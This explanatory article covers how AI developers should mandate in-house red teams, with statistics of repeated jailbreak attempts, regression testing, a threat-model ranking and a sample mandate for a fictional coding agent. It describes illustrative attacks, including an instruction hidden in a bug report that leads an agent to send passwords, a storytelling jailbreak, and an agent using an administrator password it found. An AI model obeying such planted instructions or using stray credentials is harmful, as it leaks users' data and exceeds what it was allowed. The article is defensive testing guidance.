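# Mandates for in-house AI model-testing teams

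## What is an in-house model-testing team, and what is a mandate?

An in-house model-testing team is a group of employees at an AI developer who attack the company's own models, before and after release, to find weaknesses and ways people could misuse them. Companies usually call this work red teaming, which means testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and search for failures. A mandate is the team's written authorization, covering what the team tests, what it may see and use, whom it answers to, and what happens to its findings.

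A model is the component of an AI system that turns inputs into outputs. For a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, both are mostly text. People usually use a model through a product built around it, such as Bing Chat, which Microsoft made by combining GPT-4 with its search engine. Such a product normally has safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent misuse. These include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and banning abusive accounts.

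An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can act over many steps. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes agents as systems that plan, carry out and revise tasks on their own. A chatbot can list the trains to Vienna, but an agent can also compare them and buy the ticket, so its mistakes may include buying the wrong ticket as well as giving a wrong answer.

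### What the testers look for

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a model or its surrounding system behave against its developer's intent. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, a Google report (Fabian and Crisp, 2023), gives a low-stakes example. The developers of an essay-grading model protect it against trick essays but forget to restrict access to the model itself. A student retrains it to give the best grade to any essay containing the word "serendipity". Testing with essays alone would not have found this vulnerability because it is in the surrounding system.

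A prompt injection is an instruction, hidden in material a model reads, that diverts the model from its user's task. In another of Fabian and Crisp's examples, an English teacher uses a model to mark sentences as correct or incorrect, and a pupil follows an incorrect sentence with an instruction to answer "correct". The model receives the teacher's instructions and the pupil's sentence as a single piece of text and cannot distinguish between them.

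A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose an AI homework tutor refuses to give finished answers, and a pupil gets them by asking for a story in which a teacher reads them aloud. The attacker here is the user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers have developed many jailbreaking techniques that can defeat modern systems' safeguards.

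Misuse potential is the harm a person could do with a model's help, given the model's abilities and safeguards. A model can have misuse potential without a vulnerability, or a vulnerability without misuse potential. If the tutor writes hopeless essays, a jailbreak is still a real weakness, but it won't help anyone cheat. If it writes excellent essays and has no refusals to get around, pupils can cheat with it all term without finding a flaw, and a team that only looks for flaws will miss this.

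### From war games to language models

The terms "red team" and "blue team" come from military gaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Fabian and Crisp describe Pentagon simulations in the early 1960s in which red stood for the Soviet Union. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security in the 1980s, when independent evaluators played attackers against classified systems. Security staff still use "blue team" for the people who build and run the defences that a red team attacks.

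Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. In 2023, it described the team as interdisciplinary and said its work had expanded from security holes to harmful content, including content that ordinary users run into without trying. By January 2025, it had published lessons from testing 100 generative AI products (Microsoft, 2025). Google publicly introduced its own dedicated AI Red Team in July 2023, describing it as closely aligned with the company's older team of in-house hackers, with AI specialists added.

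GPT-4 is the best-documented early case, with accounts from both OpenAI and Microsoft in the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually had 41, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. They worked with early versions of the model and with safeguards still in development. Microsoft learned of the model that October and had more than 20 of its own specialists test the raw version, to which it had added no safeguards, to find as many kinds of failure as possible. Later, more than 50 of its staff tested Bing Chat in weekly rounds, starting from the first group's list of risks, and still found new ones.

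Developers have since released far more capable models and connected them to tools, so the GPT-4 exercises show how the job took shape but are a poor guide to how today's models would perform. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the state of the art as a mix of automated and manual attacks. It considers red teaming effective at finding vulnerabilities, but notes that red teams sometimes miss them and that settings with several interacting agents are particularly hard to test.

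### Two definitions, and what they omit

The most quoted definition of AI red-teaming comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on October 30, 2023. The order defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (Federal Register, 2023). It says that the testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and that dedicated red teams most often do it, using adversarial methods. The flaws they look for can include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse.

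As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out, that definition is not limited to security and does not strictly require adversarial attacks. Read literally, it would cover a company that worked through a structured checklist with nobody playing the attacker. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists further questions the definition leaves open: which risks red teaming can catch, who besides the developer should take part and with what resources, how to report and manage the findings, and whether red teaming is enough on its own.

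Other parts of the order did address some of this. Those parts directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to hand over red-team results, and directed its standards institute, NIST, to arrange guidelines for the tests. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A 2026 order provides only for voluntary government testing, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*. The revoked order's definition is still in use, in nearly the same words, as Majumdar and colleagues' working definition.

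The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI established, defines red teaming as a structured process of probing AI systems and products for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". The word "capabilities" improves on the executive order because it covers a flawless model that writes excellent essays, which the order covers only through its mention of misuse. But the Forum's definition omits any adversary and any indication of who should do the probing. According to the surrounding text, the results should guide how risks are measured and which safeguards are chosen, and new tests should follow.

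Neither definition covers the testers' standing inside the company. Companies also use the terms inconsistently, so two developers can each say they have red teamed a model and mean quite different work. Fabian and Crisp reserve "red teaming" for simulations in which the tester plays an attacker with a specific goal in a specific scenario, and they call the search for prompts that produce bad results "adversarial testing."

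### The six parts of a mandate

A mandate must settle what the definitions leave open for a particular team in a particular company. Its six parts are scope, access, resources, independence, powers and a duty to report. The law may set a minimum for some of these, and the developer writes the rest.

Feffer and colleagues end their 2024 survey with a list of questions for anyone planning an exercise. The list covers most of these topics well but is weakest on independence and powers. It includes questions about how many testers come from outside and who is in charge of fixes, but none about whom the team reports to or whether it can delay a release. That omission is understandable in a guide to single exercises, but independence and powers are probably the hardest parts to get right for a standing team of employees.

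The scope of a mandate specifies which models and versions the team tests, which harms it looks for and what kinds of attackers it considers. Without a defined scope, testers drift towards the failures that are easiest to find. Feffer and colleagues found that some evaluators under time pressure kept returning to one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to elicit there.

The wording of the scope may matter too. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a bare request to make the AI behave badly to a named risk with subcategories. They then took five real instruction texts and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An attacking model generated 100 prompts from each of the 45 versions and sent them to five target models, for 22,500 attacks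 in total. Attacks succeeded more often with the vaguest and the most detailed descriptions of the risk than with those in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm.

The researchers conclude that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the attacker was a language model, not a member of staff, and a success rate is a poor guide to the range of harms found. The examples and definitions also appeared together in only five source texts, so their effects are hard to separate. Still, the result gives some reason to write a scope that combines one open-ended search with a few precisely described threats, and to be wary of a list of risk categories that falls between the two.

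Access means which versions of the model the team gets and how much of their internals it may inspect. A team that sees only the finished product cannot easily tell whether the model is unable to help with a task or is refusing to. Microsoft tests the base model to learn early how people could misuse it, and tests the application to find failures that depend on the product around the model. In 2023, Anthropic had biosecurity experts probe its model for more than 150 hours over six months. It taught them to jailbreak the model and gave them a secure interface without the usual monitoring and enforcement.

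Resources are time, computing power and people who know the subject. A team short of them will report the shallow failures and leave the difficult ones untested. Generative models make the shortage worse because the same input can produce different outputs. As Microsoft notes, an attack that fails the first time may work the next, so a single attempt proves little. A sensible yardstick from the 2024 question bank is whether the testers' resources realistically match those of the adversary they are playing.

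Independence means that the people whose launch depends on a good result do not choose the tests, edit the findings or control the testers' careers. Without it, a team learns to find only problems its managers will accept. Microsoft reported in a 2023 post that it had committed to "independent red teaming" of all high-risk AI systems before deployment, but it did not specify there whom the testers would be independent of.

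The team's powers are what it can require of others: a fix, a second test, a hearing with senior management, a delay. Without them, a finding is advice that the product group may ignore. Microsoft says its red team passes an issue to a separate measurement team, which judges how serious it is, and other groups then deal with it. This division of labour is reasonable, but the people who found the problem lose control of it early. Majumdar and colleagues accept that a company need not fix everything its testers find, but they insist that someone track and rank the findings, make the fixes and check that the fixes cause no new problems. They call red teaming without this merely performative.

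The duty to report specifies what the team must write down, for whom and by when. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether a test found no problems or was never run. Of the six exercises in the 2024 survey, only half led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and some organisations withheld theirs as too sensitive. Withholding may well be right for findings about weapons, which is a reason to keep a full internal record and a less detailed public one, and to decide in advance who can compare the two. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a workshop report, also lists who can verify the findings as something to consider after an exercise. The record should include the testers' instructions, since results are very hard to interpret without them.

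### Who else tests, checks and polices

Outside evaluators, such as the 41 experts OpenAI used for GPT-4, do much the same work as the in-house team but are not the developer's employees. Staff get early and continuous access and know how the product fits together. Outsiders have more distance from the developer, and some have knowledge that no company has on staff. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says that finding many of the highest-risk failures requires languages, regional understanding or specialist expertise that no single internal team can fully replicate. Microsoft has responded with unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, though the money still comes from the developer. IEEE Spectrum reported that Micah Zenko, who wrote a history of red teaming, wants both independent validation by third parties and company teams that include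 more than engineers and hackers. Embedded evaluators are a middle case, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to that of its staff.

Internal auditors check whether the company has followed its own rules, and they can check the testing team's work as part of this. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from computer security that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one could lead people to share less about possible vulnerabilities. Engineers who expect to be graded will probably say less about the parts of the system that worry them, which are the parts a red team most wants to hear about.

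Content moderators apply the company's rules to real users' posts, conversations or accounts, mostly after release, while the testing team tries out abuses that may not have happened yet. The two kinds of work can overlap. At Google, the Trust & Safety department does the red teaming for content abuse, and the AI Red Team draws on its findings. Quality assurance is more similar to model testing than any of these, since it also tests the product before release, but it checks whether the product does what it should for its intended users.

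## How does adversarial testing differ from quality assurance?

Quality assurance checks whether a product meets its specification, the developer's statement of what it should do, under expected use. Adversarial testing searches for the worst behaviour someone could bring about. In the homework tutor example, a quality tester would check that the tutor explains fractions correctly, answers within a few seconds and refuses when a pupil asks outright for finished homework. An adversarial tester would play a pupil who keeps trying to get the finished homework through stories, role play and other languages. The tutor could pass every quality check and still hand over the answers within the first hour of adversarial testing.

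| | Quality assurance | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A sample of expected use, chosen in advance | Whatever the tester thinks might work, changed after each result |
| Stopping rule | The end of the test plan | The end of the time, the money or the ideas |
| Measure of success | A high pass rate | A new and serious failure |
| Staff | People who know the specification and the users | People who know the attackers and the harm |
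| Output | A failure rate to compare with a threshold | An example others can reproduce, with its likely cause |

A quality assurance team decides in advance how many prompts to run and stops when it has run them, while an adversarial team has no set endpoint and stops when it runs out of time or another resource. Finding nothing after two days of adversarial testing is therefore much weaker evidence than finding nothing after two months. A mandate should require the team to report its effort along with its findings.

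Quality assurance and adversarial testing also measure success differently. Finding fewer failures is good news from a quality team, but from an adversarial team it may only mean that the testers were inexperienced. Rewarding testers for the number of failures they find doesn't solve this, because fifty rewordings of one trick would count for more than a single finding that explains why the trick works. Majumdar and colleagues warn against treating red teaming as a hunt for "gotcha" flags. They want the team to ask what the company did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions.

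Many attacks on AI don't require a PhD in computer science or mathematics, according to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026). Google's AI Red Team plans each exercise around the abilities and goals of a chosen attacker, which a quality tester has no reason to do.

At companies, the two kinds of work overlap more than the table shows. For example, Microsoft looks for harmful content that ordinary users run into, which is close to quality assurance with a broader definition of a defect.

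### Why one pass proves little

Traditional software normally gives the same output for the same input, so a tester can run each check once. Generative models usually produce their words partly at random, so the same input can give different outputs. According to Microsoft's training page *What is AI red teaming?*, the company invested in automation partly so that its testers could repeat the same test many times.

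Fabian and Rosenblatt describe the change at Google as a shift from a deterministic to a probabilistic mindset. They consider attacks on AI closer to social engineering, in which a con artist talks an employee into opening a door, than to the reproducible exploits of conventional security. Models cope well with random noise in their inputs, but an attacker can deliberately keep probing for the point where a model starts to misbehave.

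*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that when researchers sent identical requests repeatedly, one refusal did not rule out a harmful answer on a later try. The measured success rate of these repeats depended heavily on the grading method. It was 100% when a check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and 42% when the researchers read the answers informally. The phrase check can count an incoherent answer as a success if it contains no refusal. Testers therefore need to report success rates along with the number of tries and the grading method.

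### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a quality assurance team runs 10,000 ordinary prompts and the model fails on two. That 0.02% failure rate would satisfy most people buying a homework tutor.

Now suppose an attacker has a program that makes 5,000 tries. If every try has the same chance p of success and no try affects any other, the chance that a single try fails is 1 − p, and the chance that N tries all fail is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

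1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − (1 − 0.0002)^5000 ≈ 63%

The 0.02% figure is useful to both the quality team, which cares about the typical conversation, and the attacker, who needs only one success.

Two failures are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval for two failures in 10,000 is about 0.002% to 0.07%, which puts the attacker's chance of success anywhere from about 11% to 97%.

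Rates this low occur in published tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from the company's automated attacker, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. At that rate, the formula gives a 92% chance of at least one failure in 5,000 tries. But prompt injections in material the model read through a tool succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, about 75 times as often. A failure rate depends on both the model and the method of attack. TechRepublic cautions that these percentages count successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in real use.

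### Why the tries are not independent

The formula illustrates the problem well but is poor for forecasting. As *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out, someone attempting a jailbreak changes the prompt after each failure, so later tries depend on earlier ones and may well be better. The developer may also notice and ban the account at try 40.

The targets also differ, which shifts the result in the opposite direction. The table compares the formula with prompt injection results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which covers a test by the security firm Gray Swan, and from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

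| Model | Success in one try | Number of tries | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula overshoots every time, and by a lot at 100 tries. This is probably because some attacks almost always fail no matter how often the attacker repeats them, while others work quickly, so an average across both kinds doesn't accurately describe either.

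Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for this variation by giving each harmful request its own chance of success. They assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that survive N tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), which is much slower than (1 − p)^N. The exponent α is small if many requests are nearly impossible to break. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

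They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse with repeated tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on a single try but more successful by the fifteenth. A team that tests each attack only once could spend its time defending against the one that is less successful over repeated tries.

### Why one reusable attack matters more than the average

Two AI tutors can both fail on 0.02% of prompts in different ways. Tutor A might have a 0.02% chance of failing on any prompt, while Tutor B always fails on one prompt in every 5,000 and never fails on the rest. A quality test that runs each prompt once cannot distinguish them, and an attacker who tries 5,000 different prompts has about a 63% chance of making either one fail at least once.

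The two tutors are very different after the first successful attack. The attacker who beat Tutor A got lucky and has to start again, while the one who beat Tutor B has a prompt that always works and can post it on a school forum the same day. Tutor B's failure rate then depends on how many pupils paste in the prompt, so the old average of 0.02% no longer applies.

Real models fall somewhere between the two. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, mostly researchers at Anthropic, sampled many answers to each query to estimate its "elicitation probability", the chance that this particular query produces the unwanted behaviour. With a different probability p_i for each query, the chance of at least one failure in n queries becomes

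1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

and much of the total often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. These worst queries turned out to follow a fairly regular pattern as the number of queries grew. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to predict the worst query in a much larger set. In forecasts for 90,000 queries from a test of 900, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases.

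The method gives a developer some warning of failures that a small test would never produce. But a factor of ten is still a wide margin, and the method assumes that users' queries come from the same source as the test's. The attackers in the misuse experiments also did not adapt to the model's answers.

### What a clean result is worth

Quality teams often see no failures in their tests. The rule of three is the standard way to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to doctors and surgeons who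 had not yet had a disaster with a procedure.

A clean run of 10,000 prompts therefore puts the bound at 0.03%. At that rate, the attacker with 5,000 independent tries would still succeed 78% of the time.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%, but only if the scenarios were independent and typical of real browser use. This is a good result, but 129 scenarios can't show that the problem is solved.

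Clean results are still strong evidence about common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research lab of the security firm APIsec, calculates how often a flawed model would pass a 520-prompt test without a failure. A model that fails on 1% of prompts would pass only 0.5% of the time, but one that fails on 0.1% would pass 59% of the time, and one that fails on 0.01% would pass 95% of the time. So a few hundred prompts are enough to catch a tutor that is often rude, but far too few to rule out a rare catastrophe.

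Test prompts are also rarely independent, because writers tend to produce them in families from a common template. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family. The test then provides only about half as much information as its size suggests, which roughly doubles the upper bound.

A larger test would help with all of this, but not against attackers who choose their inputs. The rule of three covers only inputs drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose a tutor gives away the answers only when someone asks in Latin. Ten thousand ordinary prompts might not include any Latin, so the bound of 0.03% would be correct for ordinary pupils, but the failure rate for a pupil who asks in Latin would be 100%. Kaur makes the general point that clean results on one set of inputs, however many, put no upper limit on failures on another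 set unless there is a separate reason to think the two sets are alike.

That reason is often missing. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This shows only that the collections don't resemble ordinary use, and their designers never intended them to. Whether they resemble real attacks is unknown, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

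In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. Most of these defences had let through almost nothing in their original tests, but the adapted attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

An adversarial team that finds no failures can't show that the failure rate is low by counting each prompt as a separate trial. If an expert makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, they count as one trial in Kaur's terms. With one trial and no failures, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 95%, which is too high to be useful.

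A team's failure to find a weakness can carry more weight if the team has also tested its methods on a control, a model that the company knows to have the weakness. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of sound ones. If it then fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is weak fall by a factor of nine. If the team instead breaks 85% of sound models, the odds fall by only a third. These rates are illustrations from Kaur, and real ones would be hard to measure, especially for sound models, since nobody can be certain of having one. Even so, a team that has never tried its methods on a model with a known weakness has little basis for interpreting its failure to find one.

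### From a finding to a regression test

One of the eight lessons from Microsoft's tests of 100 products is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It makes models easy to compare, but it measures kinds of harm somebody has already thought of. Microsoft argues that new abilities can bring unfamiliar harms, and that some harms depend on the product around the model, so people have to look for them.

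Once adversarial testers have found a fault, it makes sense to turn it into a regression test, which the team reruns after every change to make sure the fault has not come back. Suppose the testers discover the storytelling jailbreak that gets finished answers out of the tutor. They first repeat the request to see how often it works. Then they write variants that use a play or a letter instead of a story, each with different homework, and keep some of them from the engineers who will make the fix. Otherwise the engineers may just block the word "story" and think they have fixed the fault. The testers also decide what counts as a failure, which should be the presence of a finished answer, because the absence of a refusal is an unreliable sign.

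The team also needs to choose how many times to repeat the test. If the trick worked one time in 20 before the fix, then 20 clean runs afterwards are weak evidence that the fix worked, because the unfixed tutor would produce 20 clean runs in a row 36% of the time. By the rule of three, the team would need roughly 60 clean runs to put the rate below 5%. The rule is reliable here because the team is asking about the same inputs it has tested.

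The quality team can then add the finished test to its collection. Microsoft notes that changing the model, or the standing instructions a developer gives it, can change its responses in ways that only testing will reveal, so the team has to rerun these tests after each update. It should also check that the tutor will still tell a child a story.

After a few years, an adversarial team may have thousands of regression tests. Running them takes time and produces a weekly number that managers like, so the team can easily end up doing little else. It has then become a quality assurance team, because it uses inputs chosen in advance, stops at the end of a list and reports a pass rate. The engineers know most of the tests and can train the model to pass them, so the pass rate may rise without the model becoming any harder for a determined attacker to break. Kaur distinguishes a model that has learned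 to refuse particular wordings from one that reliably avoids the harm, and suggests reporting how much more successful new families of attack are than familiar ones.

Majumdar and colleagues think much of the testing companies now call red teaming could be structured and automated. They also liken red teaming to acceptance testing, the check a customer makes before taking delivery of software. The comparison fits a collection of regression tests better than it fits the search that produced them, because acceptance tests need agreed criteria and the search looks for failures that nobody has written criteria for yet. A mandate can keep regression testing separate from the search by having the adversarial team hand over each regression test once it runs reliably, and by judging that team on the failures it finds that no existing test would have caught.

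## What should the mandate cover, and what does the law require?

A mandate limits the search for new failures to certain harms, model versions, stages of development and use, and kinds of attacker.

### Harms

A general-purpose model needs tests for at least seven kinds of harm.

| Harm | What the testers try to find out |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in software well enough to help an intruder |
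| Chemical and biological weapons | Whether it gives a malicious person help they could not easily get elsewhere |
| Manipulation | Whether it can deceive or pressure people effectively, including thousands of them at once |
| Fraud | Whether it will write convincing scams or impersonate a real person |
| Abuse imagery | Whether its safeguards block sexual images of children and intimate images of real people without their consent |
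| Data theft | Whether an outsider can make it reveal or send away private information |
| Unauthorised acts | Whether it goes beyond what its user allowed, for example by using a password it came across |

Unauthorised acts differ from the rest because they can happen without anyone wanting them to. Testers look for them by giving the model an ordinary task with a forbidden shortcut available and checking whether the model takes it.

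The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a July 2025 guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, has a shorter list. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter must always consider four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. They must also look for other risks of a similar scale. The four don't include fraud or abuse imagery, so a company that copied the list into its mandate could miss the crimes its users are most likely to suffer, though it would be fairly well prepared for a catastrophe.

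### Versions and stages

The team should attack the bare model and the finished product, each with and without safeguards, because results for one version don't carry over to the others. Testing the bare model without safeguards, including a "helpful-only" version that has had no refusal training, shows the most help anyone could get, even a thief who copies the model and trains away its refusals. The bare model with safeguards is roughly what other companies receive when they build on it, and the finished product with safeguards is what most of the public uses. Testing the product without safeguards shows how much danger its tools add, since a model that can only describe how to break into a computer system may be able to do it once it can run programs.

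The differences between versions are also worth reporting. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to compare the risks with safeguards in place against the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. If the risks are much greater in the second case, the company is relying heavily on its safeguards and should test them accordingly.

Testing needs to start during training, when short automated checks can warn the team that one of the model's abilities is growing faster than expected. The Code provides for these checks at trigger points the company sets in advance, for example after a certain amount of computing. The team should run a full test before employees start using the model, because they may give it access to the company's own code and systems months before the public sees it. The team should run another full test on the exact version the company intends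 to release.

After a model's release, new tools, further training or an attack posted online can make earlier test results obsolete. If a deliberate change seriously undermines a signatory's case that its model is acceptably safe, the signatory must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. With a few exceptions, it must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

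### Attackers

Attackers range from curious beginners to well-funded, possibly government-backed groups. A beginner has the most to learn from a model but is also the most likely to fail at the parts of a crime the model can't do. A well-funded group could do those parts but may hardly need the model's help. A finding therefore means little until the team states which attacker it applies to.

Describing attackers by their skill, money and time gives testers a specific level of capability to match. For example, "five experienced programmers with €1 million and six months" is more useful than "a sophisticated criminal group", which could mean almost anything.

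Nobody can test every combination. Seven harms, four versions, four stages and four kinds of attacker make 448 combinations. Testing each one for 20 working days, one after another, would take a team about 36 years. Many combinations make no sense, such as a beginner attacking a model that is still in training, but even a tenth of the total would be too many to test.

### From a threat model to a ranked test plan

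A threat model describes who might attack, with what means, for what goal and by what route. Writing one narrows a huge set of possible combinations to a few specific scenarios that the team can rank.

Mender is a fictional coding agent whose maker trains its own model. Customers give Mender access to their code, and it fixes bugs, runs the program to check that the fix works and downloads any other software it needs. In one threat model, a stranger with some programming skill posts a bug report on a customer's public project and hides an instruction in it. Mender reads the report, follows the instruction and sends the stranger the customer's passwords.

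For each story, the team estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. It multiplies the two to get an expected loss per year. But a large expected loss isn't enough to justify a test, because testing can reduce some losses much more than others. The team therefore also estimates what share of the loss its findings would prevent and how many tester-days (days of work by one tester) the test would take. Mender and the figures here are fictional.

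| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss | Share testing would prevent | Tester-days | Loss prevented per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes Mender send passwords to a stranger | 20% | €2 million | €400,000 | 50% | 10 | €20,000 |
| Mender finds an administrator's password and uses it to finish a task | 50% | €300,000 | €150,000 | 60% | 5 | €18,000 |
| A criminal group uses Mender to break into other companies | 2% | €100 million | €2 million | 20% | 40 | €10,000 |
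| A beginner uses Mender to build a fake bank website | 60% | €50,000 | €30,000 | 30% | 3 | €3,000 |

The criminal group accounts for by far the largest expected loss but ranks third, because the tests are slow and would prevent only a fifth of the damage. With 55 tester-days, the team can run the first three tests but has to leave out the fake bank website.

The order in the table is uncertain. If the chance of the criminal scenario were above 4% instead of 2%, it would rank first, and few people could say with confidence which figure is closer to the truth. Signatories of the European Commission's Code must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they may use a label such as "moderate" instead of a number. Numbers are still useful because they show colleagues exactly what they disagree about. If the head of security believes the chance is 2% and the head of research believes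 it is 10%, they can argue about that figure rather than about whose test is more important.

Money is also a poor measure of some harms. A company shouldn't drop its biological weapons tests because fraud tests prevent more financial damage per day. It is better to set aside a minimum amount of testing time for harms that could kill many people, and rank the rest.

The team then chooses a version and a stage for each test. It tries the hidden instruction on the finished product with its safeguards on, since that is what the stranger would face. It tests Mender's use of stray passwords before employees start working with Mender. For the criminal group, it begins with the helpful-only model. If that version can't break into a well-defended practice network even with expert help, the team can spend less time on the safeguards meant to prevent break-ins, and may have three days for the fake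 bank website after all.

### A one-page mandate for a coding agent

Mender's maker gives its testing team four people for 20 working days before each release, or 80 tester-days. The mandate might read as follows.

| Subject | Clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | The team tests Mender for data theft, cyberattack, fraud and unauthorised acts. The base-model team tests for weapons, manipulation and abuse imagery, and shares its results. | Mender's access to code and the internet makes the first four harms worse. Naming who covers the others stops them from falling between two teams. |
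| Versions | The team receives the helpful-only model, the bare model with its refusals and the complete product. It can switch off each of the product's safeguards separately. | When an attack on the product fails, the team needs to know what stopped it. If only one filter did, an attacker who gets past that filter will succeed. |
| Stages | Automated checks run at every major training milestone. The team runs full tests before staff use Mender, before public release and after the addition of any new tool. | Staff will let Mender into the company's own code. Each new tool also gives attackers another route. |
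| Attackers | The team plays a beginner with a free week, a skilled programmer with €5,000 and a criminal group of five with €1 million. It does not play national intelligence services. | Anyone can check whether the testers' resources matched these. The exclusion tells executives which attackers a clean result does not cover. |
| People and time | Four testers get at least 20 working days with the release version. At least two have three years' experience in software security. Further training restarts the clock, unless its only purpose is to fix one of the team's findings. | A rushed team finds mainly shallow failures. Without the restart, the company could swap in a nearly untested model on day 19. |
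| Priorities | The team spends 55 tester-days on its ranked plan, 15 on an open-ended search and 10 on retesting fixes. | The plan keeps testers from drifting towards easy failures. The open-ended search may find a threat that nobody thought to rank. |
| Computing | The team may spend €200,000 per release without further approval. | Rare failures take thousands of tries to find. If the product group approved each purchase, it could block the tests it feared most. |
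| Rules of engagement | Testers attack only isolated copies of systems and use fake passwords. | Mender can act on real computers, so a successful test could do real damage. |
| Independence | The team's leader reports to the chief risk officer, who is not responsible for any product. | People who are waiting for a launch should not decide the testers' pay. |
| Powers | A severe finding delays release until the team has retested the fix or the chief executive overrules the team in writing. | The company may have good reasons to accept a risk, but a named person should have to do it. |
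| Report | Within ten working days, the team gives executives a full record of its methods, effort, findings, failed attacks and untested scenarios. It also checks the summary in the system card, the company's public report on the model. | Executives cannot interpret a clean result without knowing the effort behind it. A public summary can easily make a result sound better than it was. |

The product group would probably object most to restarting the clock. If engineers retrain the model on day 18 because it writes slow code, the launch moves back by almost four weeks for a reason unrelated to safety. That is a long delay, but without the restart, the company would release a model that the team has attacked for two days while telling customers about the 18 days it spent on a different one.

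The exception for fixes protects the schedule and the testers, who would come under heavy pressure to stop finding faults if every finding delayed the product group by another four weeks. But the exception could also let new faults through, because retraining a model to fix one fault can cause another elsewhere. The ten days for retesting should therefore include some attacks unrelated to the original fault.

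### What Article 55 requires

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law requiring adversarial testing. Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, which includes running and documenting adversarial tests. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers outside Europe have the same duties if they offer the model in the EU.

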